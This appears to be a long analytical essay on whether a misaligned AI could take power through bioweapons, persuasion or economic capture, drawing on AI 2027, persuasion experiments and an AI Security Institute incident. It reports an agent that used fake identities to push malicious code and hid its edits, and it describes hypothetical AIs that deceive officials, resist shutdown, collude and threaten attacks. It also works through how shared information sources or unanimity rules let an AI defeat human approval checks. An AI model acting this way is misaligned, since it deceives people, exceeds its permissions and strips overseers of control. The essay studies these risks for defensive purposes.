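He puts the overall reduction at perhaps 10 to 20 times, if not more, and says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. Measles is commonly estimated to have an R₀ of 12 to 18, which would give an R between 0.67 and 1. The claim therefore holds for most of that range, but with no margin at the top. The individual factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes each measure works as well in combination as it does alone.

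Even with R below 1, the people exposed in the original release would fall ill, and some would infect others. With an R of 0.8, each initial infection leads to 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including the first. An attacker that infected a million people directly would therefore cause about five million cases, which would be a catastrophe but would leave most of humanity alive.

The calculation also shows how capture could undo a physical defence. The scenario's pathogens spread quietly, so people would quarantine only if a test warned them. If the AI controlled the testing network and suppressed the warnings, the factor of 3 from quarantine would disappear and the total reduction would fall from 18 to 6. A disease with an R₀ of 15 would then have an R of 2.5 instead of 0.83, and it would spread through most of the population even with the filters and lamps still working.

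Buterin argues that if an attack would probably fail even in part, an AI that already held a powerful position would have a strong reason not to attempt it. His argument therefore does not require humans to win cleanly. He accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and that his biological measures do not cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules).

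This is a good argument against the final step of the race ending. Consensus-1 waits unusually long before its betrayal because it wants to be sure of success, so a serious chance of failure would probably make it wait longer or leave people alive. But by then it controls the governments, the armies and most of the industry, and it could keep all of them if it called off the attack. Deterrence at that stage could save billions of lives without ending the takeover. If the deterrent were a threat to shut the AI down, it would also require people who were still free to do so.

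### Three preconditions

Buterin himself says that the success of these countermeasures depends on three conditions:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
2. Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
3. Consensus-1 does not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

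The first and third conditions are about capture. Air filters can limit infections only if someone decides to install them and the authority that runs them is not working for the attacker. In arguing for physical defence, Buterin thus assumes some success against institutional capture and persuasion, which physical defence does not block.

He thinks the first condition may or may not hold. Some countries have centralised police forces and others have local ones, and new security technology will force governments to choose again. They might all come to depend on one supplier, such as the American data company Palantir, or they might combine locally developed and open-source systems. The choice affects how many separate organisations an AI would have to capture.

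Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about the second condition than most cybersecurity experts. He expects developers to use AI to find the flaws in critical software before they release it, which would take away the attacker's advantage. Part of his evidence is thin. He cites a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. His other argument is harder to dismiss: if millions of superintelligent copies cannot write secure code for essential systems, superintelligence is less powerful than the scenario assumes.

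He recommends a more fragmented media landscape for the third condition, along with personal AI systems that warn their users about manipulation. He thinks it would be very difficult to get everyone using these systems in the time the scenario allows, but suggests that giving them to politicians, civil servants and key company staff might be enough.

Because of these conditions, he prefers making potential victims harder to hurt, which he calls "armor the sheep", to having a central power hunt for threats. A powerful AI could subvert a central surveillance system and use it to attack. Kokotajlo (2025), replying in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that protection was preferable where available but pointed out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since nobody could give everyone body armour. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to make sure the most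 powerful AIs are trustworthy.

### Who would build the defences?

Buterin wants individuals to have AI systems that are loyal to them. Kokotajlo's main objection, in his reply on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI risk, is that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. A small company might manage it in 2028, but by then Agent-5 could obstruct the company through regulation or distraction. The leaders also see no need for a second opinion, because they think OpenBrain has solved the problem.

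Kokotajlo also distinguishes surviving an attack from winning a war. France might build a power grid and computer networks that no AI could hack, which could prevent a sudden total victory. But to stop Consensus-1 altogether, France would still have to defeat robot armies produced in the United States and China. He concedes that events would probably be messier than *AI 2027* describes, perhaps involving a war instead of a clean strike, and that if superhuman AI arrived later, there would be more time to build defences.

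Buterin assumed that if the strongest AI could cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with filters and lamps. Abram Demski objected that in this scenario the defensive technology would come from AI, and that the best AIs all belong to one coalition, which may include the second-strongest. If a vaccine or sensor threatened the coalition's plans, its AIs could fail to invent it or deliver a poor version.

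Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, doubted that people would build the defences in advance. He had not read Buterin's essay and was repeating a general challenge. He asked why no one had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that some chatbot users develop. He added that even after COVID-19, governments neither stopped laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous nor invested heavily in rapid defences. These examples are about political will, and they count against physical resilience in every threat model, even those where it would work well.

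Tom Davidson questioned whether an AI could withhold defences without exposing itself. He imagined OpenBrain's staff asking an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects while human experts drew up their own list. If the experts found a very good idea that the AI had left out, the staff would have some evidence of sabotage and could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't go to so much trouble and that the effect was uncertain.

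Kokotajlo replied by comparing Consensus-1 to OpenAI. Many people want to prevent OpenAI's leaders from gaining unaccountable power, and outside experts could list reforms that the company has not made. The missing reforms cause little suspicion, because people disagree about which ones a well-meaning company would make. Consensus-1 could likewise fund many showy defensive projects and neglect the ones that would stop it, and people would not agree that the gaps proved bad intent.

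Lukas Finnveden thought the comparison understated the staff's influence. He argued that pressure for reform from the US government and an overwhelming majority of civil society would have a substantial effect on OpenAI, and that OpenBrain's relationship with its AIs was closer to that case. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company that was united behind defensive work and distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining one where the leaders trusted the AI and a few junior employees were worried.

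Davidson's test could work while the company's leaders still have doubts, but Kokotajlo's objection applies once those doubts are gone. Whether society gets its sensors and filters in time therefore depends partly on whether the AI has already won the leaders over.

### More than one developer

The other disagreement concerns how many companies reach superhuman AI at about the same time. Kokotajlo expects power to concentrate. As he understands the race ending, the leading companies and their AIs absorb, recruit or crush their competitors during 2028, though the published text does not spell this out. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. But at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects the extra work of making one to delay a company by more than three months.

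Davidson thinks a six-month lag is tolerable because large physical projects take years for both the attacker and the defender. He also thinks it could be enough for one of several companies to succeed, which would be a reason not to merge them into a single project. Finnveden can imagine a government buying military AI from several suppliers so that no one system commands all the forces. But he worries that the systems might all be misaligned and cooperate against humans.

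Davidson asked why AIs would side with each other. A single defector could inform on the rest, and humans can offer AIs deals backed by legal institutions. An AI that is breaking the law to seize power is less credible when it promises to share the proceeds. Finnveden supports trying such deals but thinks that people would probably fail to offer enough and that sufficiently capable AIs would learn to cooperate with each other.

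*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, explores some of these possibilities. In it, two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, and one of them has an AI, Elara-3, that is aligned with human wishes. An AI-run hospital update has already killed four patients, which makes the public and the government more alert. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the government has the two AIs examine each other. Agent-4 obscures the results, but the president still orders its shutdown in October 2027, before Agent-4 gains the political influence that Agent-5 acquires in the race ending.

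Agent-4 secretly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and later spreads its code across the internet. More than a dozen countries start using it, and it gains influence over their weapons, partly by hacking. It estimates that it and its Chinese ally have only a 10% chance of a successful takeover, so it bargains. The misaligned AIs threaten to use conventional and biological weapons, and Elara-3 and the American government agree to a secret deal that gives the misaligned AIs three-quarters of the resources of space.

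Physical resilience would have mattered much more here than in the race ending. The misaligned AIs would probably lose an all-out war, but they get so much because Elara-3 wants to avoid the death and destruction it would bring. If cities could withstand a pandemic and attacks on their infrastructure, the threat of war would be weaker and the humans could demand more. Resilience would not have stopped governments that feared American dominance from inviting Agent-4 in.

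The scenario's lead writer is more optimistic than his colleagues that companies can align their AIs, and says this partly explains why Elara-3 turns out well. The difference from *AI 2027* therefore reflects some changed assumptions as well as the number of competitors. The two sides of the 2025 debate partly agree on policy. Buterin wanted slower progress and a wider spread of AI capabilities, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project was proposing to delay superintelligence to 2040 and to spread power across more companies and countries.

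### When the attack comes first

The clearest contrast with the race ending is an AI that attacks before anyone depends on it. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* distinguishes a gradual takeover through deployed systems from a rapid pre-deployment "blitz" that exploits existing weaknesses. An AI might attack that early because it expected its developer to discover its goals or replace it with a newer model within months.

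Suppose such an AI escapes from a laboratory, shuts down the power grids of several countries and has criminals release a pathogen. It has no factories or armies, and no officials rely on its advice. The blackouts and the illness are obvious, so people know they are under attack. Governments, hospitals and repair crews are damaged but free to respond, and the testing network's results go to people who want to know the truth. Buterin's full 18-fold reduction could apply if the equipment was already in place.

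The attacker also still depends on humans to run the factories and power stations that supply its chips and electricity, a problem that Consensus-1 has solved by 2030. Too much destruction may disable the AI itself, but if it does too little damage, the survivors can find its computers and switch them off. Stockpiles, spare communication links and fast repairs allow more people to join that search. In this case harm tolerance protects control as well as lives, because the AI's victory depends on society being too badly damaged to fight back.

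Whether a filter or generator helps prevent a takeover therefore depends on the order of events. If the AI uses destruction to gain power, limiting the damage may defeat the attempt. In the race ending, the AI takes control first and kills people later. Resilience at that point could still save a great many lives, but it would do little to restore human control, because the AI would already run the economy and the armed forces.

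Agent-5 avoids an early coup because it might fail, so preparations that made early attacks less likely to succeed could make the slower route more attractive. That may still be worthwhile, because a delay gives investigators and rival developers more time to uncover the AI's plans. In the race ending, about two and a half years pass between the coup that Agent-5 rejects and the release of the pathogens. But the delay helps only if someone uses it early, since in the scenario plausible human control ends at the beginning of that period.

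### How much a scenario can show

*AI 2027* shows that its sequence of events is coherent, not that it is likely. Its authors call their task impossible and compare forecasting the AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They consider their forecast much less grounded after 2026. When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for such systems to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

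A detailed scenario comes true only if every step in it happens, so a reader should not treat a vivid one as a forecast of its details. Buterin made this point about *AI 2027* and applied it to his own arguments, which he called speculative. To illustrate with an invented figure, if each of the seven steps in the table had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a chance of 0.8⁷, or about 21%. That would not be the chance of a takeover, since an AI that failed at one step might find another way.

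Some of the plot choices could also have been different. Kokotajlo has since called it a flaw that Agent-4 accepts being shut down in the slowdown ending, because a real system would probably resist. If the AI were more aggressive, destruction would start earlier, and physical resilience would matter sooner. He also challenged Buterin to write a scenario in which the defences succeed, and predicted that the hard part would be explaining who builds them and when.

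The most important step in the takeover is the leaders' growing trust in Agent-5. AI 2027 deliberately avoids giving Agent-5 the power to convince anyone of anything, and claims that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Writing a scenario doesn't test that claim, though experiments on how well AI systems persuade people can test part of it.

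## How far could an AI gain power by persuading people?

AI systems have outperformed champion debaters and professional canvassers at persuasion in experiments, but these experiments were short text chats with paid participants. A takeover would depend on changing what voters, engineers and officials do when the stakes are high.

An AI could use persuasion to gain power in at least three ways. It could shift the opinions of large numbers of people, perhaps to defeat a law that restricts AI. It could pressure a few key people, such as an engineer who controls access to a network. Or it could become a trusted adviser whose advice is nearly always good, and exploit that trust on the few occasions that matter to it. The experiments described here mostly concern the first way, mass persuasion.

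### Contests with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, supported the research and employs five of the eight authors. The team preregistered all four experiments, publicly recording its plans before collecting the data.

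In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups' final ratings, after adjusting for their initial ratings. They did not tell participants whether their chat partner was human.

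The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
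|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems shifted attitudes by about 13 points, and no individual human had a larger estimated effect in the first two experiments. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the human groups.

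In the second experiment, 43 debaters returned for eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their past conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their messages became 19% longer and their conversations contained 54% more checkable claims, but the gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

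Limiting the AI's messages to roughly human length and speed had a much larger effect. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, those who made more claims persuaded more, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

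The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the amount of material it can produce rather than from exceptional rhetorical skill. This advantage would matter less in a meeting where everyone speaks at the same pace, but could matter more if the AI wrote all the briefing papers.

### From opinions to actions

To gain power, an AI would need people to act, not just agree with it. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassing firm had raised £824,297 over seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

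Many of the same researchers studied political action in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant went to another website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

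The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. Facts were best at changing opinions, but an approach based on facts about the issue produced the fewest signatures of the eight tested. Even that approach added 16.2 points. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI seeking political influence might therefore not need to convert its opponents, because it could get sympathisers to write to their representatives or give money. However, signing a petition is a small step, and the experiments did not test whether people would make a serious personal sacrifice.

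### How large the effects are, and how long they last

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move than opinions about policies. In a December 2025 *Nature* study, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris supporters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Trump, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", but substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, note that effects reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure, about which voters probably had weaker prior opinions.

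More powerful models may not be much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. From the trend across models, they predicted that ten times as much training computation would add 1.6 points of persuasion, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The team also made a small open model about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o by generating at least 12 replies each time and using a second model to pick the most promising one, so persuasive AI is unlikely to remain limited to a few large companies. The methods that made the models more persuasive generally also made them less accurate.

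Tailoring the message to the listener added only 0.4 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a written message.

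The effects fade gradually. The 2025 study found that 36–42% of the initial shift remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai put the figure at about a third for the election study. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted the people who had talked to experts or AI systems five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. People who had talked to the AI about Save the Children no longer gave detectably more than others. The team had not preregistered this follow-up, but it covers a longer period than earlier studies of AI conversations.

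### The sceptics' case

Sceptics doubt that effects like these could give anyone control of a society. The researchers who ran the contests set out much of the sceptics' case themselves. People ignore most political messages, whereas the experiments paid participants for their attention. Online messages differ far more in how many people they reach than in how well they persuade, so reach may matter more than skill. Platforms can require proof of identity, which would keep some AI systems out. People may also cling to what they already believe.

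The effect of persuasion on an electorate depends on how many people the AI reaches. If an AI persuades a tenth of the electorate to have a 14-minute conversation, and each of these people moves by 12.9 points, the average across the whole electorate moves by 1.3 points. If the effect then fades to 1.9 points per person, the average shift falls to about 0.2 points. The initial shift might decide a close referendum the next day, but it would not keep an AI in power.

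Reach is less of an obstacle for an AI that people already use. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, so a misaligned model in a popular product would not need to compete for their attention. It could also repeat its message before the effect wore off, though it is unclear whether repetition makes the effects last or grow. But a chatbot that promoted the same view in millions of conversations would leave millions of transcripts, and journalists or rival companies could ask it the same questions and compare the answers.

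The experiments provide the least evidence about officials. Their participants were members of the public who had little to lose by changing their minds about a policy or giving away a few pence. No experiment tested whether an AI could persuade a minister to act against her party or an executive to give up part of his company, and none gave the AI lasting control over someone's decisions. A person whose job depends on rejecting an argument may be much harder to convince.

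The fading of persuasion also matters less when a single decision is enough. If an AI persuades an engineer to give it access to a network, the access remains even if the engineer later has second thoughts.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

An AI agent recently tried to get a real person to make such a decision. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes tests in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the tests 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

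In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, where anyone could propose a change but a human maintainer had to approve it. The agent researched the maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the change. A member of the public who was also suspicious opened the code in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

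AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a badly written prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. Nobody gave the agent instructions for or against deceiving people. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real. The agent was trying to complete its task, and nothing suggests that it was seeking power.

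The incident gives some support to both sides. An ordinary maintainer resisted a capable AI that had done its research and was willing to lie. But one refusal is weak evidence of how often people would refuse, and AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that cybersecurity specialists responded by warning against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. AISI noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the activity began, because its monitoring picked up data leaving through an anonymity network. The attempts at persuasion had not triggered an alarm at AISI.

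### Would several approvers be safer?

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent*, RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater (2025) build part of a defence on the unreliability of persuasion. They start from the idea that even a superintelligent AI has to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics, so engineers can base safeguards on those limits. In their main example, two people exchange a secret message that an AI tries to read. Each time the researchers assume a more capable AI, the two people add another layer of protection, such as keeping the encryption keys offline.

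An AI might get around such protections by persuading the people who operate them. Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that this would be risky for the AI, because persuasion can fail and the target may report it. Organisations could make it riskier by requiring several people to authorise an action, or by splitting a secret key so that no one person holds all of it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to make attacks harder and more likely to be detected, but they do not claim that this would make a system invulnerable, and they say the idea still needs testing.

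Suppose an action needs the approval of five people, and an AI has a 30% chance of persuading each of them. If their decisions are independent, its chance of persuading all five is:

0.3⁵ = 0.00243, or about 0.24%

The AI would also probably be caught. If each person who refuses has a 50% chance of reporting the attempt, each of the five has a 65% chance of staying silent, either because the AI persuaded them (30%) or because they refused but didn't report it (35%). The chance that all five stay silent is 0.65⁵, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one reports the attempt is about 88%.

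Both results depend on independence. Suppose instead that all five rely on the same source of information, and that 20% of the time the AI uses it to mislead all of them at once. Each person's overall chance of being persuaded is still 30%. In the other 80% of cases, the chance for each person, q, must then satisfy:

0.2 + 0.8q = 0.3, so q = 0.125

The AI's chance of persuading all five becomes:

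0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵ ≈ 0.20, or about 20%

This is more than 80 times the earlier figure, although no individual has become easier to persuade. Testing the approvers one at a time would not reveal the problem. Adding another five people would not help, because the shared source would still mislead everyone 20% of the time. If the organisation kept five approvers but made the shared source fail only 2% of the time, the AI's chance of success would fall to about 2%. Separate sources of information therefore protect the organisation more than additional approvers do. The fake identities in the AISI incident undermined independence in a similar way by making one agent look like several people.

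A rule that everyone must agree can also help the AI. If five people have to approve its shutdown, the AI only needs to persuade one of them to refuse. If it has the same 30% chance of persuading each person and they decide independently, it succeeds about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). Organisations should therefore require several approvals to give an AI more power, but let one or two people shut it down.

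The reliability of the wider framework is also doubtful. Human attackers have already defeated some protections of this kind. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, reached Iranian nuclear equipment that was not connected to the internet. Strong encryption does not help if an insider agrees to pass on the message. About two decades ago, Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence in a series of role-playing games and tried to talk human gatekeepers into releasing him. He won some games and lost others. This fits the claim that persuasion is uncertain, but it is not reassuring for a defence that must hold every time.

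The practical difficulties may be greater. Governments would have to require several approvers for weapons, laboratories, power stations and many other systems, and review the arrangements as AI improved. This could take years, and few leaders are likely to begin unless they believe the danger is real. But such a defence would also work against human criminals and hostile states, and against an AI built by any company or country.

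### The trusted adviser

The shared source in the calculation could be an AI system that all five approvers consult. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay published in 2026, argues that officials might let this happen because the AI would nearly always be right, which would make it sensible to believe. This differs from the way people tend to imagine AI persuasion, as a salesman's pitch that a sensible person can resist.

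The author gives the example of a busy politician whose AI tries to convince her, falsely, that her longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. The AI tells her so in its usual helpful tone. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has hardly been at work lately. A think tank report fabricated by the AI concludes that his foreign policy advice has been consistently poor. She gets angry emails, some from real constituents and some synthetic, about an issue that he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for evidence on the other side, it gives her the weakest counterarguments it can find.

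She also remembers ignoring the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. She may think hard about the accusation and still side with her most capable adviser. More likely, she never examines it closely, because it resembles other surprising but true things the AI has told her. Several sources seem to confirm it, and she does not know that they all lead back to the same AI.

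The essay answers three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to matter. The author replies that officials already use it in their daily work. The second is that people are hard to convince of things they have reason not to believe. The author responds that an AI could usually fit its claims to a person's interests and existing beliefs, and that officials who distrusted a very capable AI would lose ground to those who trusted it. The third is that someone might expose the lie. The author replies that the AI may control what the politician reads, and that one person contradicting it may not outweigh everything else she has seen. For example, tobacco executives maintained for a long time that smoking was safe, despite many attempts to correct them.

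A rival AI could be more convincing than a lone human critic, but it would need both the motive and the opportunity to expose the lie. Even then, the politician might dismiss the lie as an ordinary mistake, or start trusting the rival AI instead.

An official would find such a lie hard to catch. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 factual claims to a minister in a year. It makes 19 honest mistakes and tells one deliberate lie, so it is right 98% of the time. If the minister's staff check 50 claims at random, they have a 5% chance of checking the lie. Even if they find it, it looks like another honest mistake. Checking every claim would take away most of the benefit of having the AI.

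The minister could also target checks at decisions that affect the AI's own power, such as who supervises it, what it can access and which of its critics keep their jobs. A misaligned AI would probably save its lies for these decisions, and there are far fewer of them than of other decisions. The minister could have people verify every claim behind them without using the AI, however reliable it had been on other subjects. In the essay's example, the politician could call the think tank or ask the adviser where he had been. The lie goes undetected because nearly everything she learns passes through the AI, so the argument is much weaker for an official who still has other sources.

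The experiments support parts of this argument. People in the contest study were poor at spotting false claims, and the AI persuaded them by supplying more information than a human could. The fading of persuasive effects would also matter less for the adviser, since it could speak to the politician again before each decision. But the participants in that study were talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. A longtime human adviser has that trust, though an AI could also earn it through several years of good advice. Tailoring messages to individuals has added little so far, but the researchers gave the models only some personal details and opinions, not years of someone's correspondence.

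The essay's author claims only that an AI could convince people of beliefs slightly outside normal opinion, such as a false accusation against a colleague, and does not expect it to convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. The author assumes that the AI is better than humans at every job that can be done remotely, is trying hard to deceive, and faces no special countermeasures. The argument is plausible on those assumptions. Testing it would require a study of officials who had worked with an AI for months, but the conversations in the experiments lasted minutes.

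### Defences against manipulation

Media literacy is a common proposal, but existing results give reason to doubt that general warnings will be enough. Participants in the election study knew the AI would try to persuade them, and many changed their ratings anyway (Nature Asia, 2025). Labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive either, according to research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite in the contest study. Teaching people to recognise AI-generated text would be of limited use if they still believed it. Knowing the subject may help a little, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 among less-informed ones. None of these results directly tests media literacy courses, which might teach people to check claims rather than just be wary.

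Personal AI systems that warn their users about manipulation, as Vitalik Buterin proposes, address the problem of volume more directly. When an AI makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, a person cannot look them all up, but another AI could. It could also point out relevant facts that the first AI left out. A tool that only removed false claims would not stop a skilful persuader from misleading people with a selection of true ones.

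A defensive AI has to be loyal to its user, though, and Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that anyone would know how to ensure this in time. It also has to be independent, because if it came from the same developer as the adviser or drew on the same fabricated reports, it would only be another approver that relied on the shared source. People would also have to keep using it, even when it slowed them down or told them things they did not want to hear.

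Slowing the AI down was the only measure in the contest study that removed its lead over experts. An organisation could do the same by limiting an AI to a short written case and giving people time to check it. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, so this limit would reduce the problem without removing it.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests several measures that would make a coordinated deception harder. Governments could avoid giving all copies of an AI a large shared memory, and could have AIs with conflicting goals check each other's claims. Outside researchers could test whether models tell the truth and draw public attention to any lies they find. Developers might also offer an AI a reward for reporting its own deception. The author thinks these measures would help but does not expect them to solve the problem.

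A waiting period comes closer to harm tolerance than any of these defences, because it can help even after people have been persuaded. Since most of the effect in the experiments wore off within months, an organisation could ask people to confirm an important decision some weeks later, before it became difficult to reverse. No experiment described here tested this. A waiting period would probably work best against a single burst of outside pressure, and badly against an adviser that was still briefing the same people when they were asked to confirm.

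## How far could an AI gain power by acquiring money and making itself needed?

Under economic capture, an AI has less need to persuade people because they depend on it. If one system handles a company's orders, deliveries and payroll, managers may go along with its proposals even if they distrust it, because they cannot run the company without it.

In small trials since 2025, AI agents have run shops with real money, mostly with poor financial results. This is evidence that those agents could not have earned their way to power. But an AI could also gain influence by managing resources that people entrust to it.

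### From earning money to becoming necessary

A misaligned AI that started with nothing would have to go through roughly five steps:

1. Obtain money. The AI could sell services such as programming, trade on financial markets or commit fraud. A user could also simply give it a budget.
2. Keep the money somewhere. The AI could use a company's accounts, stolen login details or a human partner who signs on its behalf.
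3. Hire people and rent computing power. Employees can do physical work and deal with officials, and more computing power lets the AI run more copies of itself.
4. Reinvest the profits so that the business grows.
5. Become a supplier that customers cannot replace.

The last step is what gives the AI power over other people. However rich it is, an AI has little power over customers who can easily leave, but it could have great power over a hospital that cannot operate without it, even if it has no money. Money can also buy political influence, and the East India Company went from trading in India to governing much of it.

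### Nineteen doublings

Suppose an AI has $10 million and reinvests everything until it owns 1% of the world's personal wealth. The wealth bands in UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) add up to about $518 trillion at the end of 2025. They cover 56 markets, which the Swiss bank estimates hold over 92% of the world's wealth. One per cent of the total is $5.18 trillion, so the number of times the AI must double its money is:

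n = log₂($5.18 trillion / $10 million) = log₂(518,000) ≈ 19

The time this takes depends on the growth rate. The target also rises as world wealth grows. World wealth grew by 10.8% in 2025, which was unusually fast and partly reflected a weak dollar.

| Growth of the AI's wealth | Time to reach $5.18 trillion | Time to reach 1% if world wealth grows 10.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% a year | 59 years | 109 years |
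| Doubling every year | 19 years | 22 years |
| Doubling every quarter | under 5 years | about 5 years |

For comparison, UBS reports that billionaires' wealth recently rose by close to 25% in a year, partly because there were more billionaires. An AI that earned only the average return would not increase its share of wealth.

Doubling every quarter means growing 16-fold a year, and several things would get in the way. Other firms could rent the same model or build a similar one, and prices would fall once they offered the same service. Demand is also limited, and a trading strategy that works with $10 million may fail with $10 billion because the AI's own purchases would push up the prices it pays. Regulators take months to approve bank licences, medicines and large mergers. Banks, tax offices and journalists would also investigate a company that grew so fast. In the final quarter, the AI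 would have to gain $2.6 trillion, about a fifth of the personal wealth the world gained in an average quarter of 2025.

These obstacles grow with size, so the early doublings would be easier. After ten doublings, the AI would have about $10 billion. That is only 0.002% of world wealth, but it could pay for a lot of computing power or lobbying. The obstacles would also be weaker if the AI were far better than every competitor, or if the whole economy were growing extremely fast, as the robot economy does in *AI 2027*.

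### What AI shopkeepers have earned

Andon Labs, a startup in San Francisco, has run several of the public trials. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines run by AI agents. The agents used six language models and served more than 500 people. Sales totaled a little over $14,000 before costs. The company monitored the agents for power-seeking and deception as well as business skill.

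One of its partners, the AI developer Anthropic, let a modified version of its Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's office. The model, named Claudius, lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the team switched to newer models and gave Claudius customer records, a web browser and a list of what it had paid for each item. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

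Anthropic found that making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them was one of the most effective changes. Adding an AI "chief executive" helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused and tripled the number of refunds. Both AIs were ready to agree on a price for onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius had no direct access to payments, so it had to check with a human before buying anything. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated a similar machine into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

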